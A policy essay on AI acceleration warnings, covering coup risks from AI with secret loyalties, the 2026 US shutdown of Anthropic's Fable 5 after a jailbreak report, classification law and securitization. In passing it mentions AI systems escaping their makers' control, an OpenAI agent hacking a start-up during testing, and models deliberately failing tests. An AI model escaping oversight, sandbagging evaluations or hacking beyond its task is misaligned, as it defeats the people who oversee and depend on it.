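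Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that groups of up to 100 chips escape monitoring. The number of chips needed would have to fall a thousandfold before someone could train the model without being monitored. That would take about 6.3 years if the number fell by a factor of 3 each year (ln 1000 / ln 3) and about 1.7 years if it fell by a factor of 60. If progress ran ten times as fast, it would take about seven and a half months in the first case and two months in the second. The two-month figure combines the fastest estimate with a very large acceleration, but it is less time than METR needed for its review.

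A dangerous model is also hard to get rid of after training. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights. The weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and companies make many copies during training. No one yet knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore rates developing such a model as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett gives continued improvement in training methods the same rating, but governments could still undo the political influence of AI companies or a refusal to allow inspections.

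Barnett adds that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Governments should therefore act before the evidence is clear, and at a minimum require companies to report on their AI capabilities, especially the automation of research. They could also use outside audits, interviews with employees and permanent inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

This is a good argument against waiting until a warning is certain, but it is much less convincing as a reason to tell a president first, because most of Barnett's plan needs technical staff, money from a legislature and agreements with other countries. A government that hasn't tracked its chips also can't do much with an early warning.

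The argument also depends on what the government does with the warning. Barnett expects strong incentives to build a model that can automate AI research, because its dangers may be harder to see than those of a model that could directly cause harm. A president warned in secret that such a model was close might start a secret national programme. Barnett lists state research programmes closed to foreign inspectors among the obstacles to international restraint, so an early warning could make restraint harder.

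A president might also do very little. After reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News.

### The risk of telling the executive alone

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a reason to worry about a president who acts too effectively. Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and enough refusals can stop a coup. Advanced AI could remove that check by doing the work of those soldiers and officials.

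They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others then use. Or a few officials or project leaders could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons development, persuasion and strategy. Their remedies include stronger oversight of AI projects and sharing the most capable systems among several parties.

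Their argument is mostly about access to AI systems, but being the only one who knows about an advance can lead to exclusive access. A president who alone knew that a company was about to pull far ahead could demand early use of its models, place allies in the project and restrict who else found out. Courts, legislators and political opponents can't object to an arrangement they don't know about.

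Knowing that a company has doubled its speed doesn't give a president the company's models, and a summary figure such as "twice as fast" is no use for running a coup. Such a coup would also require AI that can replace large parts of an army or civil service, and an early warning might come well before that exists. Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the concern rests on reasoning about incentives and capabilities that can't be tested against past cases. But arrangements that a president makes early, such as sole access to a company's newest models, could still be in place when the models become powerful enough to make a coup possible.

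A more awkward objection is that not warning the government also concentrates knowledge, because only a few company executives then have the warning. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the leaders of AI projects possible plotters too. A president who is told could restrain the company or conspire with it. The argument therefore counts against any small group being the only one to know, whether in a government or a company.

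Read this way, the coup argument is compatible with Barnett's. Barnett's argument requires that someone with the power to act hear early, and the coup argument requires that someone independent of that person hear as well. A regulator can be the independent party only if the head of government can't silence it. Where that is true, the regulator should get the raw data first, because a head of government who hears an unchecked claim may overreact or dismiss it. But the head of government shouldn't have to wait for a full review. If AI were progressing at three times today's pace, an 11-week review would take up more than seven months' worth of progress at today's pace. The head of government should therefore hear within days that a warning exists and that the regulator is checking it.

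In the United States in late 2026, the order matters less, because a report to CAISSI may reach the White House almost at once. CAISSI's staff are still worth telling because they can judge the evidence, but they aren't an independent check on the president. An American company would have to find that check outside the executive branch, perhaps in a congressional committee, if briefings give the committee any real oversight.

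## What did the US government do with a private warning in June 2026?

In June 2026, senior US officials received a private warning about a new AI model. About a day later, the Commerce Department sent the model's maker an unpublished order, and the company switched the model off worldwide. The warning was about hacking, not acceleration, but the case shows how this government can react when a company privately reports a danger from AI.

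The company was Anthropic, which had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both are built on the same model, which is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted partners, who use it to defend computer systems. The company released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards.

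### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 after its release and found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of its safeguards. They promptly told Anthropic, which could fix the problem, as people who find software flaws normally do.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of the jailbreak almost by accident. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, were a concern.

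Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks. But people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan about the calls, and Anthropic later confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The government may have partly prompted Amazon's warning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

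Anthropic and the government disagree about how much notice the company had. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". An administration official said officials had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newer model, which would still mean the company had less than a day's notice.

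Anthropic didn't comply within the 90 minutes. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before. Telling some officials early evidently didn't stop others from acting later on new information.

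Some officials also seem to have wanted restrictions already. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier version of Mythos. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that this damaged trust and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Jassy's call may therefore have prompted an order already under discussion.

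### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The order didn't specify the security concern. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public explanation that weekend on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the administration had issued the order reluctantly and denied any link to an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

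Another reason may have been that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, according to a Semafor report that Nolan relays. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS), defended the order before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether the bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer leaves open how much CAISI could have checked in the day between Jassy's call and the order.

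Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing special. In its tests, several weaker models, including a competitor's, could identify the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. The weakness of the original safeguards had prompted the order, but according to Anthropic, the government's own experts at CAISI later tested both those safeguards and an improved version and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

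The order may still have been reasonable on June 12. An official who hears that a powerful hacking tool may be available to attackers can't wait weeks for a test, and a mistaken shutdown is easier to reverse than a successful attack on a bank. But officials could have asked CAISI for a quick opinion, shown Anthropic their evidence, or given the order an expiry date. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when it shut the models down.

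Anthropic's statement said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this action did not meet those principles.

### How the order worked in law

Export controls govern what American companies may send abroad. The June 12 order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such letters take effect without public notice or comment. Kessler told the committee that they also don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that an export licence involves, and that no other agency had reviewed this one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which warned of civil and criminal penalties.

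Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, identifies the two legal grounds cited in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

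Lawyers found the breadth of the order unprecedented for several reasons:

| | Earlier practice | The June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| What is controlled | Model weights, under a 2025 rule that the Trump administration abandoned | The model itself |
| Use over the internet | Not an export, according to BIS opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 | Treated as an export |
| Who needs a licence to receive it | Under the military intelligence rule, users tied to particular countries | Any foreign national in the world |

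The argument over internet use matters most, because ordinary customers never receive a copy of the model and only send it requests and get answers back. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that exchanging messages with a model doesn't release the technology, much as BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could object that a rival can collect enough of a model's answers to train an imitation. The essay replies that people can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rule exempts that version.

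Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He considers the legal framework plausible at first sight and suggests that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. But this would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block such instructions, which the two sides disputed. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power.

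No court ruled on whether the order was legal. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it. Legion's developers included Canadians working in Canada, and the company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. An order that lasts less than three weeks can end before a judge rules on it, so the government could use the same legal theory again.

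### How the order ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

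Lutnick lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to some future models, and computing power for testing and research.

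The June 30 letter reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had represented Legion, so it is hardly neutral, but Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) describes the same reservation, based on a copy of the letter that Reuters saw.

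### A request to OpenAI

While Fable was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from the national cyber director's office and the science office, and was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. On June 26, it released the model to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might have to release the model in stages, but hadn't expected to need government approval for each customer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

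CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The administration then dropped the limits, and OpenAI scheduled the general release for July 9 (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

OpenAI called its limits voluntary, and no public order required them, but it agreed to them two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that refused. Trump's June 2 executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they didn't follow the order's process.

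Several members of Congress wanted clearer rules. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Later that month, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent hacked a technology start-up during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

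### Would a warning about acceleration go the same way?

One reason for doubt is that the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge called the measures "illegal and baseless" and found that they were retaliation for the company's public criticism. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided appeals court panel nonetheless let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and that Anthropic asked the court to reconsider.

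Those rulings concern the Pentagon, and nobody has shown that Commerce acted out of spite. An administration official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why only Anthropic received an order. OpenAI's gentler treatment doesn't prove spite either, because GPT-5.6 wasn't yet public and OpenAI did what officials asked. Still, a company on better terms with the White House might get a phone call instead of an order like Anthropic's.

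An acceleration warning would also rest on different evidence. Amazon's researchers could show officials the model doing something it was supposed to refuse. Acceleration is more likely to be shown by an estimate with a wide range, like METR's 1.1 to 2.9, which officials could easily dismiss. Their quick response in June is therefore weak evidence that they would act quickly on an acceleration warning.

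If they did act, the June order would be a poor model. It restricted who could use two finished products but didn't forbid Anthropic from training a successor. Shutting out foreign staff could have slowed some of the company's research, but it could also have excluded people needed to fix the problem. Rozenshtein notes that any control that reaches employees carries this second risk.

The case is better evidence of what happens to the person who gives the warning. Jassy had raised a concern about every leading model, but the government restricted models from only one company, in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion. Herrera and Nolan couldn't establish whether Jassy expected that. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. A company whose own research was accelerating would have even more reason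 to hesitate, since its own models could be restricted.

The secrecy was also incomplete. The government didn't publish the June 12 letter, but Anthropic announced the order the same evening, and Bloomberg published the letter's text four days later. Anthropic could hardly have kept quiet, because it had just cut off a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. If the order had covered a model used only inside the company, customers would have noticed nothing, and the public would have found out only if someone who knew about the order had been free to speak.

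## Would telling government first make the evidence secret?

Telling the US government doesn't by itself make a company's evidence secret. Officials can classify what their own staff write about the evidence, but usually not the company's original records. The company may still stay silent, because officials can withhold a document without classifying it and can create problems for a company that speaks publicly.

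### What the government may classify

Most US classification rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The order stayed in force through the changes of president in 2017, 2021 and 2025. Any president can rewrite it by signing a new order, because Congress never passed it as a law.

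Under the text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, information may be classified only if four conditions all hold:

1. An official with classification authority makes the decision.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone else produce it, or controls it.
3. The information falls into one of the order's listed categories.
4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

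Evidence of acceleration would easily fit a listed category, because one covers scientific, technological and economic matters relating to national security. An official could also describe the damage without much trouble, since a rival would learn what to copy. The condition about ownership and control is what protects a private company.

The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify, they shouldn't. But the official who wants the secrecy is usually the one who applies these rules. Suppose CAISI found that the White House had ignored a warning for two months. Publishing that finding would embarrass the president and show foreign rivals how far ahead an American company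 was. An official could truthfully cite the second reason for classifying it and leave out the first.

### Company data, government assessments and contract work

Applied to the evidence for an acceleration warning, the order gives three different answers.

| Evidence | Can the government classify it? | Can the company still publish? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own data, sent voluntarily | Not the original; its power over its own copy is arguable | Yes |
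| A government assessment based on that data | Yes | Its own data, but not what it learned from a classified assessment |
| Work done under a government contract | Yes | Only what the contract and any classification allow |

Obama's order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information. An agency that receives a company's training curves didn't originate them, so by that definition it doesn't control them. A government lawyer could reply that the agency at least controls its own copy. President Carter's 1978 order was clearer. It barred officials from classifying private research unless the research drew on classified information or the government had acquired a proprietary interest in it. Obama's order has no such sentence, so a cautious company would state in its cover letter that it is lending the data and keeps ownership.

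Officials can keep the company's data from the public without classifying it. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. It is also a crime for a federal employee to leak a company's trade secrets. These rules bind the government, so they don't stop the company from publishing its own data.

The government can classify an assessment that its own staff produced. If CAISI concluded from Anthropic's records that research had tripled in speed, an official could classify that conclusion even though Anthropic could publish every figure behind it. If Anthropic then received the assessment, its cleared employees would have to keep track of which facts they already knew and which they learned from the government, and a cautious lawyer might tell them to discuss neither.

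Work done under a government contract is the easiest to classify, because the information is produced for the government. So it matters who pays for an audit. METR worked under an agreement with Anthropic, so it could tell the public where it disagreed with the company. If METR had done the same work under a Pentagon contract, officials could have classified the disagreement.

### Laws that reach private information

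Two older laws let the government restrict information that it neither owns nor produced.

The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because they are secret from the moment someone thinks of them, unless the government has declassified them.

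*United States v. Progressive* tested the idea in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no access to classified documents, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article. The government argued that the article contained restricted data even if its pieces were public. In March, federal judge Robert Warren blocked publication, writing that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur with much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in its November issue.

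No appeals court has ruled on whether a "born secret" law violates the First Amendment. The case shows that a judge may stop a private publisher when Congress has passed a law for the purpose and the feared harm is catastrophic. It also shows that a secret is hard to keep when outsiders can work it out for themselves.

The Atomic Energy Act wouldn't cover a finding that AI has doubled the speed of AI research, which has nothing to do with nuclear material. It might cover an appendix to a warning that describes how well a model designs nuclear weapons, if the examples reveal real design details, so a company should keep those details in a separate document. Congress could write a similar law for AI research. But when it passed the first version of the act in 1946, nearly all American nuclear weapons research belonged to the government. Private companies with thousands of employees do most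 AI research today, and much of the earlier work is already public.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers only patent applications. The government can order an invention kept secret if publication would harm national security, even if no public money paid for it. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent claim and face up to two years in prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer science professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device. The government lifted the order within months, after academics protested.

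The act could therefore apply to a new training method if the company tried to patent it. AI companies can avoid this by keeping such methods as trade secrets. The act doesn't cover a measurement of research speed, because that isn't an invention.

Export controls, the basis of the unpublished June 12 letter to Anthropic, could stop a company from sending controlled technical data to a foreign auditor. They are poorly suited to stopping a public announcement, because they generally don't cover published information.

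### The testing framework that nobody may photograph

The law leaves a company fairly free to publish its own evidence, but the government's handling of its AI testing framework in 2026 is a reason to be less confident that the company would be as free in practice.

Trump's June 2 executive order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified hacking test and design a voluntary framework for showing new models to the government up to 30 days early. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

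On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. It wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The tests and thresholds are classified, but Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not; officials decided not to publish it.

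The next day they met with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies to go over the framework, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so they have been relying largely on memory. Accounts differ on how much the companies already knew. Axios reports that companies had sent back edits to a draft, and Constantin names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as reviewers. But sources in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* insisted that these three companies and Meta hadn't yet seen details on the morning of the meeting. Perhaps they had seen a draft but not the final text.

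What outsiders know of the contents comes from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
- It excludes open models, which anyone can download.
- During the 30-day review, the company would store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it.
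- Officials from several agencies would do the review together.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which is probably too late for an acceleration warning.

The order, as published in the Federal Register, attaches "nondisclosure requirements" to the government's access. The phrase most naturally means that officials must not leak the company's secrets. But nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework also calls for companies to keep quiet about what the government finds. A participating company should find out before it sends anything, because the answer could affect whether it can later warn the public.

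### The demand for publication

People who agree on little else objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling", according to Forlini. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies worried that firms might not volunteer to follow rules they hadn't read.

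Even Mark Warner, who helps oversee the intelligence agencies as vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, was asking basic questions. On August 4, he and four other Democratic senators asked how the administration judges whether a model is a security risk, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators also urged the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set in law and asked for an answer within 30 days, MeriTalk reports.

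On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for records showing the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority behind it. It sued on September 1, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of these records "is measured in weeks", partly because new models were already going through the review. A memorandum filed the same day by Protect Democracy (2026) says the agencies had not given a substantive response.

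On September 9, 28 organisations wrote to Trump. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they argue that:

- a government with first access to the most powerful models, and the power to deny or restrict the public's access, owes the public an account of how it uses both
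- rules shared only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and make it easier for industry to capture its regulator
- Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own AI laws.

The coalition's case is stronger because it accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts for national security. Keeping a test secret is clearly justified, because developers could train their models to pass (or deliberately fail) a published one. It's much harder to see how a rival could exploit the number of days a review takes or how a company appeals.

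The administration has said little in reply. In August the White House didn't respond when Semafor asked for its reasons, though officials had told companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework. Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that the text was still unpublished on October 6, when two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on it. By then the White House had publicised a different document, a set of voluntary commitments on audits and internal controls that six companies signed in late September. The companies included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

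One administration's handling of one document doesn't prove that officials would also withhold a warning about AI acceleration. But officials kept the framework from the public for at least two months, even though it contains general rules rather than trade secrets or intelligence. They would have far better reasons to withhold a confidential report that AI research had tripled in speed.

### What secrecy would protect

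Some of the reasons for keeping the evidence secret are sound. Raw data could help competitors, and a foreign government that learns which company is ahead would know whose model weights to steal. The company may need weeks to improve its security. A warning could also contain examples of dangerous behaviour, such as a way for a model to escape monitoring, that nobody should publish before there is a fix.

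Secrecy can also make companies more candid. Anthropic would presumably have redacted less of METR's evidence for readers who could be imprisoned for leaking it. Officials need to see the sensitive parts to check a claim properly.

All of this supports protecting details, and some of it supports a short delay. It gives much less reason to withhold a summary figure, especially since Anthropic has published several such figures about its own research without obvious harm.

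### What it would cost

Classification would shut out most of the people able to check the warning. Ordinarily, only US citizens can get a security clearance, and many leading AI researchers are foreigners, including some who work at the AI companies. Clearances also take time. If an American expert waited six months for one while AI progressed at three times today's pace, AI would advance as much during the wait as it now does in 18 months. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI oversight to banking, where outside auditors need to understand what counts as a violation.

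Employees would face bigger risks. Under the Espionage Act, passing on national defence information without authority carries up to ten years in prison for each count. An engineer who describes the company's own unclassified data probably doesn't break that law. In 1945 a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had compiled reports on American aircraft from sources the government hadn't tried to keep secret. But an engineer who quotes a classified CAISI assessment of the same data could face prosecution, and the difference may not be obvious to someone deciding whether to call a journalist. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 wouldn't help, since a state law can't authorise anyone to release federal secrets.

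While evidence stays secret, the people who have it gain an advantage over everyone else. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes this case about the testing framework, which only invited companies have read. Early knowledge of an acceleration warning would be worth much more. A chip buyer could place orders, a fund manager could sell shares in companies about to lose business, and an official could steer a contract, all before anyone else knew about the warning.

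Secrecy also hides bad judgement. Erwin Griswold argued the government's case in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote in *The Washington Post* that their publication had posed no trace of a threat to national security, and that officials who classify documents mostly worry about embarrassment. One former insider's opinion can't settle how common this is, but Griswold had reason to defend the secrecy because he had argued for it in court.

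### Would any safeguard bind a government?

The easiest protection is for the company to write a public summary before it briefs anyone. The company should use only its own records, date the summary, and leave copies with an outside auditor and a law firm. If officials later classify their assessment, the company can show that every figure in the summary came from its own work. This doesn't bind the government, but the government would have no easy legal basis for requiring silence. Officials would need a court order to stop publication, and the Supreme Court refused one in the Pentagon Papers case by six votes to three.

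The summary is useless if the company is afraid to publish it. The Commerce Department can reimpose restrictions on Anthropic, for example. A company in that position might get a phone call asking it to delay publication, and there would be no order for anyone to challenge.

A fixed release date makes it more awkward to delay publication. Before the briefing, the company could announce that it will publish a statement on research speed on a set date, such as the 15th of the month, whatever the statement contains. If nothing is published by then, journalists and legislators will know to ask why. This commitment binds only the company, and only through its reputation. An official could promise in return not to classify the material, but a president could overrule that official, and the company would have trouble enforcing the promise in court.

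Executive Order 13526 requires an official who classifies information to set a date or event for its release, but the periods it allows are too long for rapid AI progress. If the official can't identify an earlier date or event, the usual period is ten years, and it can be as long as 25. If AI progressed at three times today's pace, ten years would bring as much progress as 30 years at today's pace.

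An independent auditor could confirm that a warning exists even if the company stops discussing it. The auditor would need the right to disclose redactions, as METR had, and could have no clearance or government contract. Again, this requires nothing of the government. It works because the auditor has the information and isn't covered by the classification rules.

Other remedies bind agencies but work slowly. People with authorised access to classified information can challenge its classification and appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies, but the public can't begin such a challenge without knowing the information exists. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 made inspectors general audit how agencies classify information, but only through 2016. A judge in a FOIA case can order an agency to release an improperly classified document. However, judges usually defer to the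 government on national security, and a lawsuit can easily last longer than an intelligence explosion.

The remaining option is for Congress to pass a law requiring the government to publish an unclassified summary within, for example, 30 days of receiving an acceleration warning, and to put the sensitive details in a secret annex. A statute would bind a president in a way that an executive order can't, but its exceptions would need careful drafting. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all records on the assassination of President Kennedy by October 2017, unless the president certified that further delay was necessary. Trump and then Biden used that exception to hold back thousands of documents for years after the deadline. A law on acceleration warnings could let a president withhold technical details in the same way, but not the existence of a warning or the date the government received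 it.

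## Does treating acceleration as a security threat lead to state control of AI projects?

State control becomes more likely when a government treats acceleration as a threat to national survival, but in the United States it would probably stop short of ownership. A president can quickly restrict who uses a model or make a company's business depend on official approval. Taking over the company is much harder because it requires the owners' consent or a law that Congress hasn't passed. How far a government wants to go also depends on whether it fears a rival country or the technology itself.

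### How an issue becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* set out the theory of securitization, which holds that an issue becomes a security matter when someone successfully presents it as one, whether or not it is the greatest danger. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, gives the example that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorism, but only terrorism has been used to justify mass surveillance and war.

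The theory has four main parts:

- A speaker with authority, such as a president or a minister, declares that something faces a threat to its survival.
- The threatened object is whatever the speaker says must survive. It is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or the planet's climate.
- An audience has to accept the claim. This can be the public or a small political or military elite.
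- Emergency measures are steps that break the normal rules, such as suspending civil rights or using force.

Until the audience accepts the claim, the speaker has only attempted to securitize the issue. A company that privately tells a president its research has tripled in speed hasn't yet securitized the issue, but it has provided information the president could use to do so.

The order of disclosure also affects whom a president has to persuade to take emergency measures. If only a dozen officials know about the warning, the president has to persuade only them, and some of them may gain power from the measures. The president would still have to persuade more people for anything that needs money or a new law.

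A government can take a danger seriously without treating it as an emergency. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyses 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, scientific organisations and the press. Some officials wrote about threats, which involve an adversary and an urgent need for exceptional measures. Others wrote about risks, which are conditions that could lead to harm and call for regulation, monitoring and safety margins. President Biden's 2023 order on AI mostly used the language of risk.

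The language officials used seemed to depend on the kind of department or agency they worked for, so who is warned first could affect how the government describes the warning. But the study is small and can't show that the language caused the policies. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that the US, the EU and China talk about AI threats in increasingly similar ways but govern AI differently because their institutions differ. This is a reason to doubt a simple link between language and policy.

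### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

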